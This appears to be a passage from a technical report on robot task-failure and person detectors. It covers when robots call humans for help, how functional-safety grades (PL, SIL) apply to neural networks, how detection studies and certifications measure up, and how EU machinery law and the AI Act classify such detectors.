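ThriftyDAgger calls for help when either of two scores exceeds its threshold. The novelty score measures how much several versions of the policy disagree about the next movement. The risk score is 1 minus a network's estimate of the chance of success. With a call budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that only 1% of earlier states exceeded. Calls from the two scores together can therefore exceed the budget. In a simulated task, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of time steps and risk at 0.79%, or nearly 2% altogether. A robot that needs more help than its budget allows, however, may fail without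 calling.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of handovers × (time to switch + time spent helping)

If switching between robot and human control takes long enough, a few long interventions are less of a burden than many short ones. ThriftyDAgger therefore returns control to the robot only when the risk is below its median, a stricter limit than the one that triggers a call, so the robot is less likely to ask for help again a moment later.

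In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings over a peg. Between calls, they played a card-matching game that needed concentration. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that call for help when they predict that the robot's next movement would differ too much from the one a person would make. The last row covers a condition in which people had no card game and watched the robots constantly, deciding for themselves when to step in.

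| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 steps |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 steps |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 steps |
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |

The method that interrupted people most did worst on both the robots' task and the card game. This fits the idea that frequent calls impair people's work, but the methods also called at different moments, so the number of calls can't explain the whole difference. Constant watching did no better than LazyDAgger, perhaps because following three robots at once is difficult.

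### A surgical robot that calls for a human

A false alarm can waste time and, if it takes a surgeon away from another patient, harm that patient. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) includes this harm in its rule for choosing between the robot and a human supervisor.

In one experiment, the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research, pulled pieces of animal tissue into a target shape. A network called DeformerNet computed each movement from the tissue's current shape, the target shape and the point where the robot was holding the tissue. The network had trained only on a simulated block of soft material. It succeeded in all 20 trials with tissue and grips similar to those in its training, but failed in 14 of 15 trials with bad grips, unfamiliar tissue shapes, or targets that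 needed several different movements in sequence.

To predict such failures, Thompson and colleagues trained five copies of DeformerNet from different random starting points. The robot carries out their average movement, and the software measures how much they disagree about position and rotation. The amount of disagreement was a poor guide to success, but its change at the start was much better:

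score = disagreement after the first step − disagreement before it

In successful attempts, disagreement usually fell sharply. If it fell by less than 0.310 for position or 0.487 for rotation, the system predicted a failure and a person took over for the rest of the task. The decision came early, but a check at the first step probably can't catch a problem that develops later, such as a slipping grip.

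The researchers wanted thresholds that minimise

misses + P × false alarms

where P is the probability that distracting the supervisor with a false alarm causes a failure somewhere else. With P at 0.1, ten false alarms do as much harm as one miss. P would be close to zero for a surgeon with nothing else to do and higher for one who is supervising several operations. Thompson and colleagues never measured it. They chose the thresholds from the error rates in 30 earlier trials.

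They then ran 20 trials on chicken and 20 on beef, using the same thresholds for both. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials.

| Signal | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 of 21 (10%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Rotation | 2 of 21 (10%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Either one | 1 of 21 (5%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |

Under the researchers' rule, the harm is 2 + 4P with position alone and 1 + 9P with either signal, where P is the fraction of false alarms that cause a failure elsewhere. Position alone is better only if P is above 0.2. Nobody has measured P, so it is not yet clear which detector to choose.

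The share of successful trials rose from 47.5% to 95% with either the position or the rotation signal. Much of this improvement came from human help, because a person took over 23 of the 40 trials when the position signal was used. Precision was 83%, but it would be about 8% at the same error rates if only 2% of attempts failed.

Which signal worked better also depended on the task. In ten trials with two robot arms, one of which a person controlled throughout, the position signal triggered seven calls for help when only one was necessary, while the rotation signal made no errors.

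### What a called person can protect against

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lets a plant claim that an alarm relying on a human response reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10. To justify a factor of 10, the alarm and response have to work about nine times out of ten. If a plant claims more, the whole chain, including the operator, has to meet the standard for safety systems. The guidance covers sites such as refineries, not robot cells, but the same arithmetic applies. If a detector catches 80% of failures in time and a person responds correctly to 90% of its alarms, together they prevent 72% of the failures, which reduces the risk by a factor of only about 3.6.

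The person also has to arrive in time. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends alarm levels that give operators enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. In the simulated household tasks described earlier, CheckVLA's typical timely alarm left 1.3 seconds to spare, while a person in the staffing example might take 2 or 12 minutes to arrive.

A person responding to an alarm can prevent harm that develops slowly or that would occur only if the robot carried on. They can clear a jam before the next cycle, remove a crooked screw before the housing goes to the next station, or work out how to free a trapped colleague. An arm moving towards someone, a closing clamp and a slipping load all need an automatic response, and where people are at risk, that response has to come from the cell's safety functions.

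A driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked automatically but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Only the automatic braking could reduce the force of the collision, because the agent responded after it had happened.

In the school-bus incident, the car had stopped correctly, but a wrong answer from a person set it moving again. In a robot cell, the gate switch or laser scanner should therefore keep the robot stopped while anyone is inside, even if the person who answered the alarm believes the cell is empty.

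## Functional-safety standards and the evidence a neural network would need

A gate switch protects a worker only if the switch, its wiring and the controller all work when the gate opens. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. Engineers grade each safety function by how rarely it may fail dangerously, and to claim a grade they need evidence that is hard to get for a neural network.

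### How the grades work

Machinery standards grade safety functions by performance level (PL), which runs from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 3 for machines, with 3 the strictest. Both scales count only dangerous failures, which leave people unprotected. A laser scanner that stops the robot for no reason has failed, but safely. If a failure detector had to protect people, a miss would be a dangerous failure and a false alarm would usually be a safe one.

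| PL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Matching SIL | Defaults in the 2025 robot standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None | – |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 | Most control functions of very weak robots |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 | Emergency stop |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 | Protective stop, enabling device, reduced speed |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 | – |

PL d therefore allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 of the 2025 edition instead lists almost every conceivable safety function in an annex and gives each a default level. A designer can choose a different level, but this requires a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. The emergency stop probably has a lower default than the protective stop because it backs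 up other safeguards and works only if somebody presses the button.

In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif assessed the risks of a robot that fetches parcels for a worker to inspect. For each hazard, they considered how badly it could hurt the worker, how often the worker was exposed to it, and whether the worker could avoid it. A dropped parcel weighing less than 5 kilograms could land on a worker's foot. This hazard requires PL b because exposure is frequent, but the injury would be slight and the worker has a fair chance of avoiding it. A faulty robot that leaves its workspace requires PL d because it could cause a serious injury and the worker would have little chance of escape.

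Many of the task failures in earlier sections resemble the dropped parcel more than the runaway robot. A detector that protected people from them might therefore need only PL b, although a hot bolt or a heavy casting would require a higher level.

### How long a test would take

Suppose that engineers wanted to demonstrate PL d simply by running a cell and counting dangerous failures. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

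chance of no failures = e^(−λT)

A clean record is convincing only if a system that just broke the limit would probably have failed by then. For 95% confidence, such a system must have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record. With λ at one in a million, this gives

T = ln(1 / 0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 0.000001 = 3 million hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so one cell running day and night would need about 340 years. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours. A hundred cells could finish a test without a dangerous failure in 3.4 years, but they would all have to run the same software in conditions like those where the detector will be used. Even a test for PL b would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years for a single cell.

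Makers of ordinary safety equipment can calculate its rate of dangerous failures instead of relying on long tests. They start with how long each component typically lasts before it fails dangerously, then allow for duplicated parts and for self-tests that catch faults early. All About Industries gives a rate below 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours for ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor that detects people near robots. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 20 million hours, or nearly 2,300 years. No comparable failure rates exist for the weights of a neural network.

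The failure detectors described so far are a long way from these rates. Imagine a cell that runs 60 cycles an hour and fails in 2% of them, where one failure in 1,000 would injure somebody unless an alarm prevented it. A detector that missed only 5% of failures would be a good one by current standards. Injuries would still occur at a rate of

60 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00006 per hour

This is one injury about every two years, or 60 times the upper limit for PL d. To stay within the limit, the detector could miss no more than one dangerous failure in 1,200. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would have to see it catch about 3,600 dangerous failures in a row.

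At their natural rate, 3,600 dangerous failures would take the same 3 million hours to occur. Inducing them would make the test feasible but expensive, and the result would hold only for failures similar to the ones induced.

### Why a network's misses need different evidence

The PL figure is useful here only for comparison, because it covers random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out. A network's misses are mostly systematic. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one that follows from a particular cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. If a network misses a worker who crouches to tie a shoe, it will probably miss the next one who crouches the same way. A second computer running the same network would miss both workers, which makes this a common-cause failure.

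Certificates for safety equipment treat random and systematic failures separately. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the ADAR sensor lists the sensor's random capability and systematic capability on separate lines. Component data support the random capability, while the systematic capability depends on how carefully the makers specified, designed and checked the sensor. A neural network could therefore run on hardware with a very low rate of random faults and still fail to detect people.

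*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should stop for people but keep working when a driverless cart comes near. Three ceiling cameras watched the area, and a standard object-detection network looked for people in the images. The test set deliberately included hard cases, such as people hidden behind boxes or completely covered by protective clothing. The network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or 25%.

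The researchers then considered combining images, so that the system would overlook a person only if the network missed them in nine consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of this would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million. The PL b limit is 10 in a million, so they concluded that nine frames would be enough, but only if the network had no systematic errors. The network did have systematic errors, including missing people who were crouching, and someone tying a shoe stays crouched for much longer than nine frames.

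Another problem with the calculation is that PL b's limit applies to an hour, whereas the 4 in a million figure applies to one group of nine frames. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups. With somebody always in view, the network would miss a person for a whole group about once every 20 hours, even if the misses were independent. Using more frames per group would reduce the number of misses but delay the stop. At the walking speed that Kurzidem and colleagues assume, 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about half a metre in nine frames.

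Since a low average error rate can't settle the matter, Kurzidem and colleagues recommend a cycle that they take from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles:

1. Describe the conditions in which the system will work, including lighting, dust, clothing and how fast people move.
2. Collect training and test data that cover every part of this description.
3. Train the network and look for the situations in which it fails, rather than just counting its errors.
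4. Fix each weakness, or change the requirement or the rest of the system, and start again.

Their own search found three groups of weaknesses: hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected clothing. They used several cameras to deal with hidden people. For unusual poses, they added conventional software that detects movement, which should help when somebody bends down but not when a person lies still.

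This kind of evidence is harder to collect for a failure detector than for a person detector, because what counts as a failure, unlike what counts as a person, changes with the part, the task and sometimes the policy. A new job could therefore require a new list of conditions and weaknesses. A conformal threshold can't replace that list, because it limits errors only on average and only while conditions stay the same.

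### What the standards offer for AI

The 2024 report ISO/IEC TR 5469 was the two standards bodies' first attempt to connect AI with functional safety in general. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It classifies AI methods by how far engineers can show that the methods comply with existing standards, and uses of AI by their effect on the system. Together, the two classifications give a rough, qualitative idea of the risk.

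Compliance is easiest to show when a model rests on well-understood physics, as with a torque limit on a screwdriver, because an engineer can work out what torque a screw should need. It is much harder to show when nobody has a scientific model of what the network has learned, as with a failure score computed from a VLA's activations.

The report also explains why ordinary software testing is not enough. Nobody writes a full specification for a learned function before training it, tests can cover only a small share of possible inputs, and conditions change after installation. Continued training is a particular problem because the network's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. A detector that keeps learning during use, like the one Sóti, Mamaev and Hein built, would need fresh evidence after each update or firm limits on how far it could change. The remedies include a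 conventional function that supervises the AI and keeps it within safe limits, a way to switch to a simpler controller, and several different methods working in parallel.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could meet or an assessor could check. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should set some. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, AI experts and functional-safety experts are writing the series together.

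Part 3 contains examples. It is listed under the ISO/IEC title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and its latest recorded stage is a committee draft on which comments closed on 11 April 2026. Experts can still change a draft substantially at this stage. That same month, Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that the specification was the most promising one in development but that nobody could use it yet.

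Developers therefore have to interpret standards written for other technology. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, tried to do this for a camera that controls who may enter a hazardous area. Their network's best accuracy was 97%, with a small group of people in a fixed setting. They attribute the difficulty to standards that assume deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output.

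This explanation is only partly right, because a trained network with fixed weights also normally gives the same output for the same input, unless it uses random sampling. The greater difficulty is that nobody can list in advance which inputs will produce a wrong output.

### Three ways to divide the work

How much of this evidence a network needs depends on its place in the cell.

| The network's job | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm | What engineers have to show |
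|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | The task goes wrong, but people keep their normal protection | Wasted time, and sometimes a needless visit to the robot | The network can't interfere with the safety functions |
| Add a stop to a certified circuit | People have only the protection of the certified circuit | Lost production | The network can stop the robot but never start it |
| Carry the safety function | A person may have no protection | Lost production | The whole function, including the network, meets the required level |

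### When the network only calls for help

In the simplest arrangement, conventional safety functions protect people and the network only monitors the task. Engineers design the cell as if the detector didn't exist. If a dropped part could burn somebody, they fit a tray or a guard, or choose a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails.

The network can then be wrong quite often without weakening anyone's protection, provided it is properly separate from the safety functions. It must not be able to switch off a safety function, delay it, or reset it after a stop. If the robot retreats when the alarm sounds, the certified limits on speed and position must still apply. Running the network and the safety software on the same computer needs particular care, because a crash or overload caused by the network could also affect the safety software.

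Some recent equipment suits this arrangement. Rocking Robots reports that the MR-1, a fenceless robot, has 47 built-in safety functions, all certified to PL d. The robot's maker presents the certification as a basis for AI-powered robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) introduces a safety architecture that is meant to let AI-based controllers run industrial robots safely. The German research institute developed it for Hitachi.

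This is the only one of the three arrangements that fits today's failure detectors without further evidence about their misses.

### When the network can add a stop

Fences and gates detect a person going in, but may miss someone who is already inside when the gate shuts. Fernández-Iglesias, Buitrago and Sahelices (2025), in *Reliable Detection of Unsafe Scenarios in Industrial Lines Using Deep Contrastive Learning*, built a camera system to close this well-known gap in a working press-welding cell, where a fence and a safety door were the only safeguards.

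The camera system and the certified circuit each send a signal of 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and the machine runs only if both signals are 1. The network can therefore stop the machine when the certified circuit has detected nothing, but it can't override a stop from the circuit. If the network misses a person, or its output sticks at 1, the certified circuit still protects the cell as it did before the camera was installed.

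The camera looks straight down, and each pixel covers about 4 by 4 millimetres. The software converts the image to greyscale so that changes in lighting matter less, and hides everything outside the cell. A network then reduces each image to two numbers, which are a point on a flat map. During training it sees pairs of images and receives a penalty that depends on the distance between their points:

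- for two images of the same kind: penalty = distance²
- for a safe image and one with a person: penalty = max(0, 2 − distance)²

The first penalty pulls images of the same kind together. The second pushes safe images and images of people at least 2 units apart. If such a pair is 0.5 units apart, this second penalty is (2 − 0.5)², or 2.25, and it falls to zero at 2 units. To check a new image, the software measures the distance from its point to the nearest known safe one and treats a large distance as a sign of danger.

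Fernández-Iglesias and colleagues chose this method partly because it is hard to rank dangers with an autoencoder. A person's foot may take up as much of the image as a drill, so the two could produce similar reconstruction errors, even though the foot matters far more.

Six different networks were trained on 2,074 safe images and 2,296 images with people. The test used 146 other safe images and 162 with people, some of them partly hidden by machinery. In every network, all the images with people lay farther from the safe examples than any of the safe test images, so a suitable threshold separated the two groups perfectly.

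The researchers also tested the networks on 699 images of objects that people might leave behind, including chairs, boxes, brushes and wires. The networks had never trained on these. The average AUROC across seven object types was 0.9984, though only 14 images showed drills and 17 showed stairs.

The paper describes worker detection as having "absolute certainty", but a test on 162 images can't show that. Even if the images were independent, a network that missed 1.8% of people would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. They probably aren't independent, because they all come from one site and many show the same people at work during set-up. The test also provides little evidence of how the camera would perform after a year of dust, vibration and new machinery.

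The result is still useful, because the system doesn't need to be perfect in this role. Suppose the door closed ten times with workers inside, and nothing else would have noticed them. A network that caught 98% of such cases would almost certainly catch most or all of the ten. However, the manufacturer can't use the network to justify a weaker door switch.

A failure detector could be connected to the certified circuit in a similar way. However, a sudden stop is not always the safest response to a task failure, for example when the robot is carrying a load on a flat tray or a part is slipping. Frequent false stops could also tempt people to disconnect the detector. And if workers trust the camera and stop checking the cell before they close the door, the extra protection could disappear even though the wiring is correct.

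### When the network carries the safety function

A network could also decide on its own whether a person is so close that the robot must stop. Developers would then need to support the network's use with a structured safety argument. The argument starts with a claim, such as "the arm will not hit anyone hard enough to injure them", and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can check. In this example, the smaller claims are that the cameras cover the whole area, the network finds people in all the expected conditions, and the robot stops in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the argument should also state the engineers' assumptions.

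*Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, supplies one part of such an argument. The work comes from CSI:Cobot, a demonstration project for collaborative robots, and appears in guidance published by the University of York. A camera above the cell sends images to a network that draws a rectangle around the operator and another around the robot. The system classes the situation as safe if the rectangles don't overlap, potentially dangerous if they overlap by up to 10 pixels, and dangerous if they overlap by more. It can then slow the robot or warn the operator.

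They used 24,021 images to train the network and 8,007 to test it, half of them from a simulator. They also measured how accurately the software converts image positions to floor positions. Repeating the calibration five times gave a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so they suggest enlarging the rectangles by 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, depending on how much confidence the user wants.

These margins allow for a person standing slightly to one side of the calculated position, but not for a person the network fails to detect. The guidance also recommends discarding detections with a confidence below, for example, 80%. This seems wrong for a safety function, because a 70% chance that a shape is a person is a good reason to stop. Wang and colleagues expect later images to make up for a missed detection, which again works only if the misses are not systematic. They state that the method is not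 certified for industrial use and shouldn't be a collaborative robot's only safety system.

Bermuth and colleagues went further and used three networks with different designs, so that one might find a person whom the others missed. Five cameras watched the parcel worker. The researchers labelled 1,100 images of ten people and compared the networks' results with the true positions of 13 points on the body, such as the wrists and knees. Two of the networks failed to locate some people to within half a metre. The third located everyone but often placed the joints less accurately.

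They tried two ways of combining the networks' results. One stopped the robot whenever the networks disagreed about how many people there were or where their joints were, which happened in 21% of the images. The other treated a position as occupied if any network placed a joint there. This method needed a margin of only 30 centimetres to cover every joint, but about 12% of the suggested joints were more than half a metre from the real ones, so the robot would sometimes stop for a person who wasn't there.

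Bermuth and colleagues describe the result as 100% reliability over a short time. Many of the 1,100 images were consecutive frames taken a tenth of a second apart, so the set amounts to far fewer than 1,100 independent tests. The researchers accept that they would need much longer trials to show an average of at least three years between dangerous failures, the minimum the PL calculation allows.

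Three years, however, corresponds to about 38 dangerous failures per million hours, which meets only PL a, not PL d. The system also had few self-tests and no duplicate of the software that compares the positions of the person and the robot. Such a design can't exceed PL b, however long its components last. A second distance monitor and more self-tests would be fairly easy to add, but the evidence about the networks would still be difficult to provide.

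### Learned safety functions with a certificate

At least one learned safety function that can be used with robots is certified. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that NeuraSafe, the Czech company's camera sensor, had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the general functional-safety standard. Invanta calls it the world's first camera sensor of its kind to do so. NeuraSafe detects people in a danger zone and then stops the machine, prevents it from starting, or sounds a warning. The company offers it for robot workstations, production lines and other machines.

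Technický týdeník, a Czech trade paper, attributes the certification to TÜV, a group of German testing organisations. It describes a robot that slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops immediately when they enter an inner one.

NeuraSafe's SIL 1 certification shows that an AI-based sensor can be certified, but SIL 1 is one level below the SIL 2 default for a robot's protective stop. Under the 2025 robot standards, a designer could rely on NeuraSafe alone to trigger that stop only if a detailed risk assessment showed that SIL 1 was enough. Otherwise, the cell would need another safeguard that meets the default. Invanta says it is working on higher levels. Its announcement gives no miss rate and doesn't describe the evidence that convinced the assessors, so other developers can learn little from it about certifying their own networks.

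NeuraSafe, too, detects people rather than task failures. No detector of robot task failures appears to have a functional-safety certificate at any level.

A certificate may cover a company's procedures instead of a product. TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800 in August 2026. The certificate covers how a research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng manages product development, not whether a particular network detects anything reliably.

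### Whether AI belongs in the safety layer

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but opposes making it responsible for safety. Begg's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (2026) reports that Sonair, which makes the ADAR sensor, also wants the certified safety channel to stay independent of AI perception. Sonair has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument is sound, because an engineer can check a fixed distance rule completely, and the rule still works if someone wears unusual clothes or the AI supplier releases an update.

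Supporters of AI reply that conventional safeguards are crude. Bermuth and colleagues point out that a light barrier may stop the robot when the worker is in no danger, whereas many collaborative robots stop only after they have hit someone. Light contact with a hand may be acceptable during shared work, but contact with the head should never happen, and a sensor that detects only large unknown objects can't tell a hand from a head. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* makes a similar case for a camera system that distinguishes people from other objects, so that the robot doesn't have to stop for everything that moves.

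A more selective system might also protect people better in practice than a stricter one that somebody has switched off. Fernández-Iglesias and colleagues note that operators can easily bypass conventional measures, and a safeguard that constantly interrupts work gives them a reason to. None of these studies measured how often operators bypass safeguards.

The two sides disagree less about a network that can only add a stop. When the camera in the welding cell raises no alarm, the robot can still move only as the certified circuit allows. The risk is much greater if a robot is allowed to run fast whenever a network detects nobody nearby, because a person the network misses then loses protection that a conventional system would have provided. On current evidence, the opponents are right about this second use wherever the cell needs PL d.

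The supporters' best argument is that detecting whether a hand or a head is nearby could justify letting the robot work closer to a person. That argument also doesn't extend to failure detectors, because confirming that a screw has gone in straight gives no reason to relax any limit on the robot's speed, force or distance from people.

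## How European machinery law classifies such a detector

Manufacturers in the European Union must obey machinery law, though they can choose whether to follow a safety standard. From 20 January 2027 the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain AI safety software before sale. Whether a failure detector needs this assessment depends on its purpose, on what happens when it fails, and perhaps on whether it keeps learning in use.

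The regulation exempts machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories, so it wouldn't apply to most robots in the studies described so far. But a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has to comply before switching it on.

### Two definitions of a safety component

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component can be a physical device or software. It has to meet four conditions:

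- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its maker sells it separately from the machine.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine could run without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of a safety component, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026. Under the new text, a component fulfils a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property also counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

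| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose | Required | Enough by itself |
| Dangerous failure | Also required | Enough by itself |
| Danger to property only | Not enough | Enough |
| Separate sale | Required | Not required |

The first definition determines whether software is a regulated product in its own right. The second helps determine whether an AI system is "high-risk", which brings much stricter duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the AI Act's definition as independent of all others, so a detector can meet one definition but not the other.

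The July amendment was meant to narrow the AI Act's definition. According to recital 7 in the amendment's explanatory preamble, the old wording could make too many systems high-risk. The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, now determines its intended purpose. Systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation, convenience or the non-safety side of quality control don't fulfil a safety function. A new paragraph in Article 6 of the AI Act makes this exclusion binding, but the next paragraph removes it for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

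### The same code sold for two purposes

Suppose two companies sell detectors with identical code. One advertises its detector as a way to reduce downtime by calling an operator when a screw goes in crooked. The other promises that its detector will protect workers by stopping the arm before a failing task causes it to throw a part at someone.

| | Sold to reduce downtime | Sold to protect workers |
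|---|---|---|
| Safety component under the Machinery Regulation? | No | Yes, if sold separately |
| Safety component under the AI Act? | Only if its failure would endanger people or property | Yes |

A protective detector is easy to classify. The Commission's draft examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal system behaviour that could lead to physical harm and triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions. The provider can state the intended purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation or the sales material, so careless wording in a brochure could change a product's legal status.

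Whether the downtime detector is a safety component depends on the robot cell around it. The draft guidelines compare two AI systems for household heating. One makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. The other plans heating times around the household's habits. It isn't a safety component, because if it fails, the house gets cold or the bill goes up.

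A downtime detector could fall within the definition, like the gas controller, in at least two ways. A cell designer might leave out a guard because the detector is supposed to notice dropped bolts, and a bolt it missed could then burn someone. Or an alarm might make the arm retreat, and a false alarm could then drive it into a person standing behind it. The draft guidelines count false negatives, false positives, late outputs and gradual drift as malfunctions if the danger is more than theoretical. If engineers design the cell as though the detector didn't exist, as recommended in the previous section, neither problem arises and the detector should stay outside the definition.

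Detectors that protect property are harder to classify. A robot that drops a heavy casting on a fixture damages property even if nobody is nearby, so a detector sold to prevent such damage might fulfil a safety function under the AI Act. The draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss, and the amended law excludes ordinary quality control. A detector that only finds badly made parts therefore probably falls outside the definition, but one sold to stop an arm from smashing its own tool could fall within it.

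The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the amendment. They also aren't binding. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for only some safety components. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need one, and two of them concern AI. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. In both, the system must perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A protective detector that meets both conditions therefore needs an outside assessment even if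 its maker sells it as part of the cell.

The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such work. Manufacturers of some other kinds of machinery can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable standards. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that this option isn't available for the six categories.

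The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps training during use, like the one Sóti, Mamaev and Hein built, would clearly qualify if it protected people. But most of the detectors in this report, including SAFE and VLA-TuG, have frozen networks, whose weights don't change after training. The preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and experts disagree about whether a frozen network fits that description.

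Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks a network that learned its behaviour is self-evolving even if the learning stopped before sale. Its example is a safety monitor in manufacturing equipment that uses a pre-trained network to detect anomalies, which is very close to a failure detector. The regulation's stated reasons give this view some support, because they include dependence on data and opacity, and both remain after learning stops. A network that learned from examples also isn't "programmed" in the usual sense.

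Launer and Karrasch (2026) take the opposite view in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation by the law firm Osborne Clarke. They read the machinery rules on AI as excluding any system that is fully trained and no longer develops. The TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) also concludes that the rules exclude fully trained systems, and describes this exclusion as especially important in practice.

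The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, because "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained network. The broad reading is closer to the law's purpose, since even a frozen network can miss a failure for reasons that nobody listed in advance. Commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement, because Intertek and the testing companies that own TÜV AI.Lab would all gain business if more products needed assessment.

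The Commission has not settled the matter. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, and a 41-member subgroup has been working on AI safety functions. According to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), three drafting teams were due to deliver texts by 12 January 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October the AI draft still lacked full approval within the editorial group. The four chapters published so far cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The full guide is due by the end of 2026 and won't be binding.

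Four European industry associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, have asked for the two AI categories to be postponed, according to IBF Solutions. The July 2026 amendment left both categories unchanged. A company with a frozen protective detector may therefore have to choose an interpretation of the law before an official answer exists. Using a notified body takes time and money, but selling the detector without using one could turn out to be illegal.

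Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the software updates that the manufacturer foresees. An unplanned change after sale is a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk and so requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment. For example, if a factory raises a protective detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss more failures. If the cell then needs another guard, the factory may have taken on a manufacturer's duties.

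### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act classifies an AI system in a machine as high-risk if the system is either a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the relevant product law requires a third-party assessment. The dispute about frozen networks therefore also affects how the Act classifies a detector. On the narrow reading, a frozen protective detector would usually not be high-risk unless the machine needed a third-party assessment for another reason.

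The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law, to products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I. For products under Section B, nearly all of these duties apply only through the product law. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. Parliament or the Council of member states can block these acts.

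| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply, including compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements to apply to machinery |

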